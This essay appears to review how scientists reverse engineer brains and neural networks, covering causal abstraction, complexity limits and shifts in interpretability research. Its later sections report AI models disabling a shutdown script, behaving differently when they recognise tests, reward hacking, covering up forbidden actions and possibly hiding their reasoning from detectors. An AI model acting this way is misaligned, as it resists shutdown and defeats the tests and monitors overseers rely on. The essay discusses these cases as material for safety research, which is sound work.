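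Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, go further and make repair the test of understanding. On their definition, someone has reverse engineered a circuit only if they can use a short summary of it to find the smallest set of changes that would produce a desired behaviour. The summary has to be short because otherwise one could store a simulation of the whole circuit and try every possible change. The changes have to be minimal because anyone could replace the entire circuit with a better one without knowing how the old one worked. They have in mind treatments such as electrodes implanted in the brain's reward network, which a doctor might use to remove the rewarding effect of an addictive drug. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no general procedure could meet this standard for every circuit.

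However, the argument from breakdown also depends on a specification of what the system should do. A cash register that prints 4 for 8 + 6 is broken only because shops need it to add.

### Interpretability and the compiled program

Chris Olah and his colleagues brought much of this outlook into AI research by comparing a trained network to a compiled program. A compiler turns readable source code into machine instructions and discards the names and comments that helped people follow it. A network's weights resemble the machine instructions, and researchers want to recover the equivalent of the source code.

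But source code describes an algorithm, and a programmer can compile the same code for quite different processors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olah's early work on circuits already treated networks as interpretable features "connected by understandable algorithms". Interpretability researchers therefore want much the same thing as Marr did at his middle level, and differ from him mainly in order and emphasis. Marr started from the task, whereas Olah proposed to start "without a priori theories", by taking the network apart into the smallest possible pieces, finding out what each piece does, and working upwards.

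Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, doubt that anyone can work without theories. Researchers have to decide which components to examine and which behaviours to record, and those decisions rest on assumptions, stated or not. Vilas and colleagues also point out that many interpretability studies do not describe a mechanism by the philosophers' standard, which requires the parts, their activities and their organisation. These studies only identify a component that affects some behaviour. This can mislead people who want to change a model. In one case, researchers had located a part of a GPT model that carried factual information, but intervening there did not reliably edit the facts.

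Neuroscientists had a similar experience with speech. They had long known which brain circuits were involved, but according to Vilas and colleagues, they understood what each circuit contributed only after others had proposed the computational steps that speech requires. That history supports beginning with a specification, although the known circuits gave researchers something to test it against.

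### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a formal way to check whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, which in effect makes the mapping requirement exact. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. The network has far more variables than the algorithm, so the researcher matches each variable in the algorithm with its own group of network components, specifies which patterns of activity in the group count as which values of the variable, and ignores any components left over.

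The researcher then tests the match with *interchange interventions*. One runs the network on a first input, the *base*, and on a second input, the *source*. Then one runs the base again, but replaces the activity of one group of components with the activity it had on the source, and lets the rest of the network carry on from there. One makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact simplification of the network if the two always agree. For every intervention *i* that the matching covers,

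translation of (the network after *i*) = the algorithm after (translation of *i*).

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with an imaginary network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The network might first add x and y, store the result at some location L, and then add z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. If L holds x + y, then replacing L's activity with its activity on the source input (4, 5, 6) should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

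An output of 12 would be weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in this source is 3 larger than the matching number in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. The network would output 12 even if L held y + z or x + z. The source (4, 6, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
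| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

This is why the definition requires agreement on every swap. With 1,000 possible inputs, location L alone has a million pairs of base and source. Swaps at the location that holds z, and at both locations together, must also agree.

Real networks rarely pass every time, so researchers usually report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source is always the same as the base, the swaps change nothing and this is ordinary accuracy, which measures weak equivalence. Swaps where the source and base differ test for strong equivalence at the algorithm's level of detail. Geiger and colleagues do not set a pass mark, because some uses, including some in safety, may need a perfect match on certain inputs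 and others may not.

The 2021 paper also tried the method on a real task, judging the logical relation between two sentences, such as the contradiction between "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A network built on BERT, an early language model, got 88 per cent of the hardest test items right, and a network of an older type got 46 per cent. The proposed algorithm compared matching phrases in the two sentences and combined the results to judge the whole. Geiger and colleagues found that the BERT network partly followed this structure, and they found no sign of it in the older one. Three-number addition has proved less simple in practice. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compared the layers of a GPT-2 Small model trained to add with five candidate states: nothing added yet, each of the three possible pairs added,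 and everything added. The candidates matched the model's computation only partly.

The matching can also be hard to find. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the answers, but researchers can't tell from looking at the weights whether the network uses it. The algorithm fits only after they learn a rotation of the activations, so that each new variable mixes the values of many neurons. Because they are free to choose the rotation, some other algorithm might fit just as well.

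All these tests need an algorithm to start from. The 2021 method begins with a hypothesis, which Geiger and colleagues suggest adapting from linguistics or cognitive science. In the sentence task, they could use the algorithm that had generated the correct answers, but nobody has such an algorithm for most of what a language model does. So the most exact test available to mechanists depends on someone having already worked out a plausible way to do the task, which is what Marr wanted researchers to do first.

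### Computations that many mechanisms share

Functionalists have a further reply, based on computations that seem to recur all over the brain. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bar at one angle, say a vertical one. If an experimenter adds a horizontal bar, such a cell responds less, although the horizontal bar does not change the excitation it receives from the eye. In 1992 David Heeger explained this with a model in which the cell's excitation E is divided by the activity of the cells around it:

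response = E ÷ (σ² + sum of E over the local population),

where σ² is a constant. To take made-up numbers, let σ² be 1, let E be 4, and let the population total be 7 with the vertical bar alone. The response is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. If the horizontal bar excites other cells and raises the total to 15, the response falls to 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25.

Neuroscientists have since found this *normalisation* in many neural circuits, and call it a canonical computation. Because different circuits may carry it out by different biophysical means, functionalists infer that the details of any one circuit cannot explain why the computation is so common. They argue that it is common because it encodes information efficiently. A neuron can fire only so fast, and dividing by the surrounding activity keeps its responses within a usable range. Wajnerman Paz (2017) classes this with the optimality explanations that biologists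 often give.

The Gabor function is a harder case for mechanists. It is an equation for the striped patch of the visual field to which one of these cells responds. None of its terms corresponds to a part of the circuit, so it fails the mapping requirement completely. But functionalists say it helps explain why the patch has that shape, because no other shape is better at registering both a pattern's location and the spacing of its stripes.

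Mechanists can answer that normalisation fits their view. The mapping requirement lets a model leave out biophysical detail, and Heeger's equation has a term for the activity of neighbouring cells, which inhibit the cell in his model. Wajnerman Paz similarly concludes that canonical computations support some pluralism about explanation but are compatible with mechanism. For the Gabor function, a mechanist can instead say that efficiency explains how the cells' receptive fields came to have their shape, which makes the explanation etiological. It then needs evidence that efficiency influenced how the cells evolved or developed, the same evidence that Danks asked of Bayesian models.

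Accepting that answer means conceding that some good explanations in neuroscience do not describe a mechanism. This concession is smaller than it may seem, because neither efficiency argument could show whether a particular circuit divides through inhibition from its neighbours or in some other way.

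## The objection that the aim is too ambitious

Marr and the mechanists disagree about where to start, but both aim for an account of the system that a person can follow. Some critics think this is too ambitious. A brain or a large network might not divide into parts that make sense, or finding those parts might require a search too long for any computer. In practice, two of the best-equipped interpretability teams spent years trying to work out networks in full, and both have now turned mainly to other things.

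### Complexity

Herbert Simon gave the standard reason for optimism. He thought that complex systems are usually *nearly decomposable*. In the short run, each component behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Many companies work like this. On any one afternoon the accounts department can ignore the sales staff, and over a year it needs to know how much they sold but not what they said to each customer. If brains are also nearly decomposable, researchers can study the parts one at a time and then combine the results.

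Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, calls this the fundamental assumption of those sciences and wants researchers to abandon it. His main example is the cortical column. Many neuroscientists believed that the cortex consists of one small circuit repeated many times, and large projects such as Blue Brain set out to simulate the brain on that basis. But the density and types of neurons per column vary between species, some species have no visible columns, and nobody has found the microcircuit that computes the supposed basic function.

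That is a good argument against columns but a weaker one against decomposition because, as Schierwagen acknowledges, researchers can give up on identical units and look for different ones. He makes two further arguments meant to rule this out.

One objection is that working back from behaviour to its causes is an *ill-posed* problem, in the sense that it has more than one solution. This is true of the decimal and binary cash registers, but only if the researcher watches them from outside and never breaks any part of them.

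The other argument comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. He called a system *simple* if a computer could run every model of it, and *complex* if it contains loops of mutual dependence that no such model captures. Taking a complex system apart destroys the loops. Schierwagen concludes that since the brain is complex, reverse engineering it "must necessarily fail". But his evidence concerns strong, nonlinear interactions between parts, which computers routinely simulate. He doesn't show that the brain is complex in Rosen's much more demanding sense. An artificial network can't be complex in that sense, at least as far as its own arithmetic goes, because it already runs on a computer.

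Miłkowski replies that decomposition never required the whole to be a simple sum of its parts. A cash register adding 18 and 26 illustrates this. The tens wheel on its own would turn 1 and 2 into 3, but it shows 4 because 8 and 6 make 14 and the units wheel passes on a carry. Working out what each wheel does in isolation would not give the total, but the register can still be decomposed if the explanation includes the carry. Schierwagen describes his opponents as treating the interactions between components as negligible, which is a stronger claim than Simon's.

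The register is easy to understand because so little passes between its wheels, whereas each layer of a language model passes thousands of numbers to the next. Schierwagen quotes the biologist Richard Levins on systems whose parts have evolved together, so that it is no longer obvious what the proper parts are. This seems a fair description of a trained network, and it is a reason to expect the work to be slow and some first guesses about the parts to be wrong.

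Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply the complexity objection to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. But meteorologists do divide the atmosphere into parts, such as fronts and areas of low pressure, and explain the weather by how these interact. The comparison is therefore an argument against starting with the smallest parts, but a much weaker one against looking for parts at all. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, in which researchers use patterns of activity across many neurons as their units and amplify or suppress them. This still involves examining the inside of the system, but at a coarser scale.

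Their argument about length is harder to answer. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and people want an explanation about a paragraph long, which is under a kilobyte. The explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of at least a billion. If that were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been far smaller.

A specification doesn't have to contain enough information to rebuild the model, so this objection isn't decisive. "It adds" describes what a cash register does with every bill without describing the gears. Exceptions are a more serious problem. If a register adds correctly except when the total is £77.77, when it prints £7.77, then "it adds" is true of almost every bill but omits what a fraud investigator would want to know. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's size is used for cases that no simple rule covers, and that these cases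 are often the dangerous ones. A short explanation may therefore be accurate about what a model usually does and still be of little use for safety.

### Computational cost

Even if the right parts exist, researchers still have to find them. Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. Here, "efficiently" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

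| Class | Which yes-or-no problems belong to it |
|---|---|
| P | Those that a computer can solve efficiently |
| NP | Those where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently |
| coNP | Those where every "no" has such a proof |
| BPP | Those that an efficient algorithm using random numbers can solve with a small chance of error |

A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient solution to it would give efficient solutions to every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. The corresponding terms for coNP work the same way. Most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, but nobody has proved it.

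Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied the search for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). One problem they studied, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether a simple layered network contains a circuit of at most a given number of units that gives the same output as the whole network on a single given input.

An invented network whose units are either on or off shows why. The first layer has one unit for each job applicant, and all of these units are on. The second layer has one unit for each skill the firm needs, and a skill unit is on if the unit of at least one applicant with that skill is on. The output is on only if every skill unit is on. Finding the smallest circuit that keeps the output on means finding the smallest group of applicants who together have all the skills. This is the *set cover* problem,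 which computer scientists have known to be NP-hard since the 1970s. With 60 applicants, there are more than a quintillion possible groups.

That circuit only has to work for one input, but researchers usually want one that matches the network on many. If it must match on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit is coNP-complete. A network with 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input patterns. One mismatch would refute the circuit, but in the worst case no known method of confirming it is much faster than trying every pattern.

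Adolfi and colleagues also found that many of their problems stay hard even if the circuit's size is limited or an approximate answer is enough. But some less ambitious problems are easy. Suppose a researcher wants only a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it cannot work without. The researcher can put the units in any order and delete them from the front. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point deleting one more unit must break it. The researcher can find such a point in a network of a million units with about 20 tests, by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit left just before that deletion may be far bigger than necessary.

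In *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021), Rich, de Haan, Wareham and Iris van Rooij modelled a scientist who observes a system's behaviour and tries to infer what could have produced it. They found the problem intractable or even uncomputable at every level of explanation they considered. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij and colleagues, proves a theorem about imitating human behaviour. Suppose we can sample situations together with people's behaviour in them, and we want a program of limited length that imitates this behaviour only slightly better than chance. If an efficient randomised method could always find such a program when one exists, every problem in NP would also be in BPP, which almost nobody believes.

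Companies have built language models by training on samples, and these models imitate what people write far better than chance. This doesn't refute the theorem, but it does show how little a worst-case theorem may tell us about the cases that arise in practice. Michael Guerzhoy made a technical version of this objection, arguing that the proof lets the samples come from practically any distribution, while human behaviour follows a more specific one.

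Finding the smallest team that has every skill a project needs is a set cover problem, which is computationally hard, but firms still staff their projects. A firm that needs 100 skills and keeps hiring whoever adds the most missing ones will never hire more than about 5.2 times the minimum number of people. Researchers usually don't need the smallest possible circuit either. McDougall and colleagues explained most of what their copy-suppressing attention head does without an exhaustive search.

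Still, nobody has shown that trained networks are easy cases, and a researcher who has found one good circuit usually can't rule out that a quite different circuit would work as well. The hardness results are also more worrying if something has pushed the network towards the worst case. Developers who train a model against an internal detector may teach it to hide whatever the detector is meant to detect. One commenter on an essay about ambitious interpretability suggested that a capable system might encrypt its thoughts, and good encryption is hard to break in nearly every case, not just the worst one.

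### The changes of direction

By 2025 researchers in the field had their own results to judge by. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought the returns were "roughly nonexistent". They cite a months-long DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which the components the researchers identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. But "nonexistent" is an exaggeration. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists cases in which interpretability led to better models, beginning with a 2013 method that helped its inventors find a record-breaking image classifier. These successes, however, required understanding only one aspect of a network.

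Neel Nanda's team drew a similar conclusion in December 2025. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it announced that it had given up aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed by the progress so far, its own included, and it listed what still stood in the way:

- *Superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, sometimes across several layers.
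- Models that now work through long chains of sampled text, conversations and calls to other software, which makes the algorithm to be recovered much more complicated.
- Errors in the main tool for separating overlapping concepts, with no sign that they will go away.
- Self-repair, which muddies the results of interventions.
- The cost of building models that are easy to interpret from the start, which is too high for the most capable systems.

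A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and kept reducing the error in the rewriting. The team now regards this as a tactical mistake, because nobody could say how useful a smaller error was. They learned more once they tried using the tool for a specific task. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on the features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were still good for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

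The team now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and picks a *proxy task*, something measurable on current models that would be evidence of progress. It then tries the simplest methods first. Its favourite example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had begun to show a misbehaviour rate of 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put much effort into, did no better.

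Google DeepMind takes this to show that partial understanding can be enough, and for this purpose it was. But the 8 per cent figure is ambiguous. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes in a footnote that the subtracted direction might have contained some concept related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused the bad conduct rather than merely uncovering it. The team doubts that this happened, but ruling it out requires finding out what the direction does in the model, which means understanding a small part of the model's mechanism.

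Another of its cases required no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to obey two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. (Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally still resisted.) In Marr's terms, the researchers were wrong about the computational level at first, because they had misjudged which task the model was performing.

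*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* answers the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" with "Maybe?". The team thinks some legible structure accounts for the main features of a network's behaviour, but that a long tail of messy heuristics also affects performance. It is willing to ignore these heuristics or put limits on the harm they can do. The team therefore accepts much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about exceptions, though it still wants others to pursue full reverse engineering as one bet among several.

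Anthropic's change a year later was driven more by urgency. Its team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. The team therefore works on detecting misbehaviour that models do not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

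One of Anthropic's newer tools can describe a model at a different level of abstraction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a passage of text and another copy to recover the activation from the text. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6, the passages revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. The method gives a readable account of what the model represents, but not of how the model computed it. The training also doesn't require the text to be true. The two copies could learn to use wording that lets the second recover the activation without describing it accurately, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by independent methods.

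### The case for continuing

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in the same month that Nanda's team abandoned it. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can hold a false belief for a long time. A proper debugger shows what is happening inside the program and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks that full understanding would stay useful for longer, because people who know why a safety method works, rather than only that it works, can tell which changes in future models would break it.

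His evidence is a new, much smaller kind of circuit. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 Small handles the sentences about John and Mary. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and the explanation ignored the layers between the attention layers. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To do this, they train new models and force most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

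One of these models has to close a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. An early layer has one neuron that responds to any quotation mark and another that is positive for one kind and negative for the other. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. This is a mechanism in the full sense that philosophers use. The specification is also obvious, because the rules of the programming language determine which mark is correct.

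Gao's team also used a stricter test than the 2022 researchers, who replaced everything outside their circuit with its average activity over sentences of the same type. That average still contains information the sentences share, such as that a name should come next. Gao's team averaged over the whole range of training text, which removes most of this information.

The main weakness is that nobody uses these models. The team built them to be interpretable, and their sparseness makes them less capable. Gao thinks researchers will be able to extend the method to existing models, and names an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018, as a realistic goal. He also admits that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of. A commenter on Gao's essay raised the same difficulty as checking a circuit on every input. The commenter doubted that full understanding is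 possible even for one question at a time, because being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it.

Cammarata's findings concern ordinary models more directly, and they challenge the first item on Google DeepMind's list. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two *poles*. Roughly 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

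Part of the difference comes from better tools. One neuron seemed to respond to the *Titanic* and to unrelated things, but it often predicted the word "boat", which a tool that analysed only earlier words had missed. Another part comes from a new explanation of why neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata followed neurons through training and saw them begin to detect related patterns. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might well think that the network had packed unrelated things together.

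Cammarata stresses that these percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and on how much weak activity one counts. Cammarata also works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, report a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they find that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

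If this holds up, it removes a large obstacle and makes the complexity objection look weaker than it did in 2025. The other obstacles on the list are mostly unchanged. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even 2 per cent of the poles is more than 60,000. The companion work that Shone and Dunlap summarise found that models store individual facts across many neurons, which leaves open how those neurons combine.

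### What different safety tasks require

The unfinished part matters more for some uses of the model than for others. It seems to matter least for detecting *reward hacking*, in which a model satisfies the test without doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) built detectors from the average difference between activations on simple examples with and without cheating. The detectors caught cases that another model had missed when it read the written reasoning. Building them didn't require knowing how the model cheats, but it did require knowing what counts as cheating. That depends on what the task was for, so even a detector relies on a small piece of specification.

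Checking a detector also requires misbehaviour that is common enough to test it on. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. A hypothetical detector might catch 90 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flag 5 per cent of good ones. If half of all runs are bad, about 95 per cent of its alarms will be correct. If one run in 100,000 is bad, then over ten million runs it will catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 500,000 false alarms. For rare and serious misbehaviour, people need another way to tell which alarms are real.

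Other questions are about mechanism from the beginning. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and then test it with questions. A model that has lost the knowledge and one that has learned to withhold it can give the same answers. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of such models before and after training, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. No specification of the model's answers could have shown this, and it matters because someone who finds the right prompt might recover the hidden knowledge.

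In the shutdown case, the investigators wanted to know whether the model was resisting control or was confused about its instructions, which they could test by changing the prompt. A full circuit diagram would not have helped them until they had the right description of what the model was doing and why.

The hardest task is to establish that a model will not deceive people in untested situations. One would want a specification that covers those situations, including any exceptions, and evidence that the mechanism follows it there. No current method comes close to providing this. Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that errors in interpretability tools rule out very confident conclusions, even about a model that is not trying to hide anything. He did not think that testing a model from the outside was any better in this respect, and recommended using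 both approaches.

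## The objection that the aim is too narrow

Even a complete and correct specification would describe only a finished system. Some critics think such a description leaves out too much, or that seeking one encourages researchers to see purposes where there are none. Evolutionary biologists were debating the second worry long before researchers tried to reverse engineer language models.

### Traits without a purpose

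The domes of St Mark's basilica in Venice stand on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who sets a dome on round arches gets spandrels, and the artists at St Mark's used the ones that were there for mosaics. The mosaics fit so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold them.

In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that many traits of organisms may be by-products in the same way. They accused their colleagues of splitting an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. If a trait looked less than optimal, these colleagues explained the shortfall as a compromise with another adaptation, so nothing could count against the approach. Critics of Anderson's rational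 analysis raise much the same objection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* entry describes how Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober tried to make the dispute testable by comparing two models of a trait. The first includes only natural selection, and the second adds chance or the constraints of genetics and development. Selection is a sufficient explanation only if the first model fits the measurements closely, fits all parts of the population equally well, and does better than the second. Orzack and Sober searched the literature and found only four analyses with the measurements this test requires.

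*Perverse Engineering*, a 2008 philosophy paper, makes a more radical criticism, aimed at a method that evolutionary psychologists often use. Tooby and Cosmides, for example, recommend that anyone reverse engineering the brain should learn which computations it "was built to accomplish" by studying the problems our ancestors faced. The paper argues that such methods cannot establish whether natural selection favoured a trait, or why. It rejects the assumption that all traits selected for the same function share some nontrivial properties.

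Defences against predators illustrate the difficulty. Camouflage hides an animal, while a wasp's stripes make it easy to see. No list of design features would cover both and leave out everything that isn't a defence.

This is a good argument against using a checklist to recognise functions, but a reverse engineer may not need a checklist. They can instead ask how likely a structure would be if the proposed function had played no part in its history. Moths would be unlikely to match the bark of the local trees by accident, and even less likely to also be darker wherever the bark was darker. Claims about human reasoning rarely have comparable evidence, so the criticism is stronger against them.

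Researchers could also specify functions without appealing to history. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) discusses a concept of function that, like Cummins's, depends only on what a trait currently does, so anatomists can use it without knowing what evolution selected. But researchers who leave out history need another standard for what counts as an error, such as the demands of the environment.

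### By-products in trained networks

Artificial networks seem to avoid the problem, because the people who train them write down the objective. Training also adjusts each weight according to how it affects the score, whereas natural selection mostly acts on whole organisms. One might therefore expect every part of a trained network to have a purpose.

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, make an assumption of this kind about biological circuits. They suppose that each neuron's responses are optimised to move the network towards states that are good for its function, and work backwards from the responses to identify those states. If some responses are by-products, the method will still return an objective under which they are useful.

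Even when researchers know what an artificial network as a whole was trained to do well, a particular feature may be a side effect of learning something else or a leftover from an earlier stage of training.

Both seem to happen in the toy experiments in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained networks to find an object in a maze, giving 1 point for reaching it and taking away 0.1 for every other step. The object had a fixed colour and shape, such as a red diamond. They then trained most of the networks a second time with a different object, such as a red cross. Afterwards they put each network in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

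Of these networks, 108 were trained only in mazes with no more than one object, so training had never rewarded a choice between two. Their choices were still orderly, and a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects a network would choose more often for about 90 per cent of the pairs that Brown and Young had held back.

Shape generally mattered more than colour. Training on one feature sometimes made a network value or avoid a feature that its goal did not have, which Brown and Young call *feature confusion*. This looks like a by-product of training. Networks also kept values from the first stage through the second, even when the second goal lacked the valued feature. Someone who knew only the latest objective, "reach the red cross", would have no reason to expect a network to value diamonds.

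### Explaining the learning instead

If so much depends on training, perhaps researchers should try to explain the training rather than the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording recommend something close to this because they doubt that a capable network has any compact description.

Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules in order of importance cannot lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Any small set leaves out a great deal, because the useful knowledge is spread over a very long list. They think object recognition is like Go, since so much of what a person knows about the world is arbitrary. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and often turn up in the hands of children and clowns. No general principle implies these facts, so a working model has to contain them. When they wrote,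 researchers could not easily shrink a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

Lillicrap and Kording would therefore explain what the designers chose:

- the *objective*, which scores how well the network is doing;
- the *learning rule*, which changes the weights to improve the score;
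- the *architecture*, which is the arrangement of units and connections.

All of this fits on a few pages. They suggest the same division for brains, and point out that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits. But that is 750 megabytes, hundreds of times the roughly one megabyte they think a person knows about their own language, so the limit alone does not show that the inherited part is shorter than the learned part. Their case depends on the further claim that very little of the genome carries information about the brain.

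The argument about balloons also proves less than it seems to. A telephone directory is hard to compress, but it is easy to explain how people look up a number in it. Similarly, a network's knowledge might be too long to write down while the way it retrieves and combines that knowledge is fairly simple. But in Go, the knowledge and the procedure may be impossible to separate, and nobody knows how much of a language model is like that.

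A training recipe has its own limits as an explanation. The same recipe can produce a network that sorts cats from dogs or one that sorts healthy skin from diseased skin, depending on the pictures. To explain why a network got one picture wrong, a researcher needs to know what the network learned from its data, and Lillicrap and Kording agree that nobody can communicate the data in a useful way. They leave open the possibility of a better description of trained networks, and suggest testing it by whether people could use it to write a powerful network without training.

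Studying learning doesn't remove the need for specifications either. An objective specifies what a system should get better at, and nobody has written one down for the brain. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that the brain optimises many cost functions (measures of how badly a system is doing), and that these vary between regions and over development. Anyone who proposes a particular cost function has to show that it is more than a story fitted to the behaviour, just as Anderson had to for his goals.

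Interest in training has since grown into a larger programme. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is already emerging and propose to call it *learning mechanics*. The basic rule of training is no mystery:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the error with respect to the weights),

where η sets the size of each step. Researchers can also record every quantity in the process. The difficulty is that a huge number of weights affect one another over many steps. Simon and colleagues therefore look for laws about averages, such as how a network's error falls as the network and its training data grow.

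Simon and colleagues model their approach on physics, including the statistical physics that summarises a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording had rejected that comparison for brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable and each brain cell may be unique. But the two papers disagree less than this suggests. A law about average error would not explain how a network recognises a cat, just as you can't locate one molecule from a gas's temperature. Simon and colleagues leave that kind of question to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope will relate to their work as biology relates to physics.

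Brown and Young want something in between, which they call *developmental cognitive interpretability*. They would describe a system by a few quantities people can understand, such as how much it values certain things, and predict those quantities from its training.

Their model of the maze networks works roughly as follows. Every feature has a value, and an object's value *v* is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. A network alone with the object reaches it with probability eᵛ ÷ (1 + eᵛ). Training on an object raises the values of its features until *v* reaches a ceiling. To take made-up numbers, let the ceiling be 4, start every value at 0, and let all features learn equally fast:

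| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, because the network has learned to value red. Training only has to add 2 more points, and it gives one each to red and cross. The network ends up valuing diamonds more than crosses, although its latest training rewarded it only for reaching a cross. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would tend to choose the diamond.

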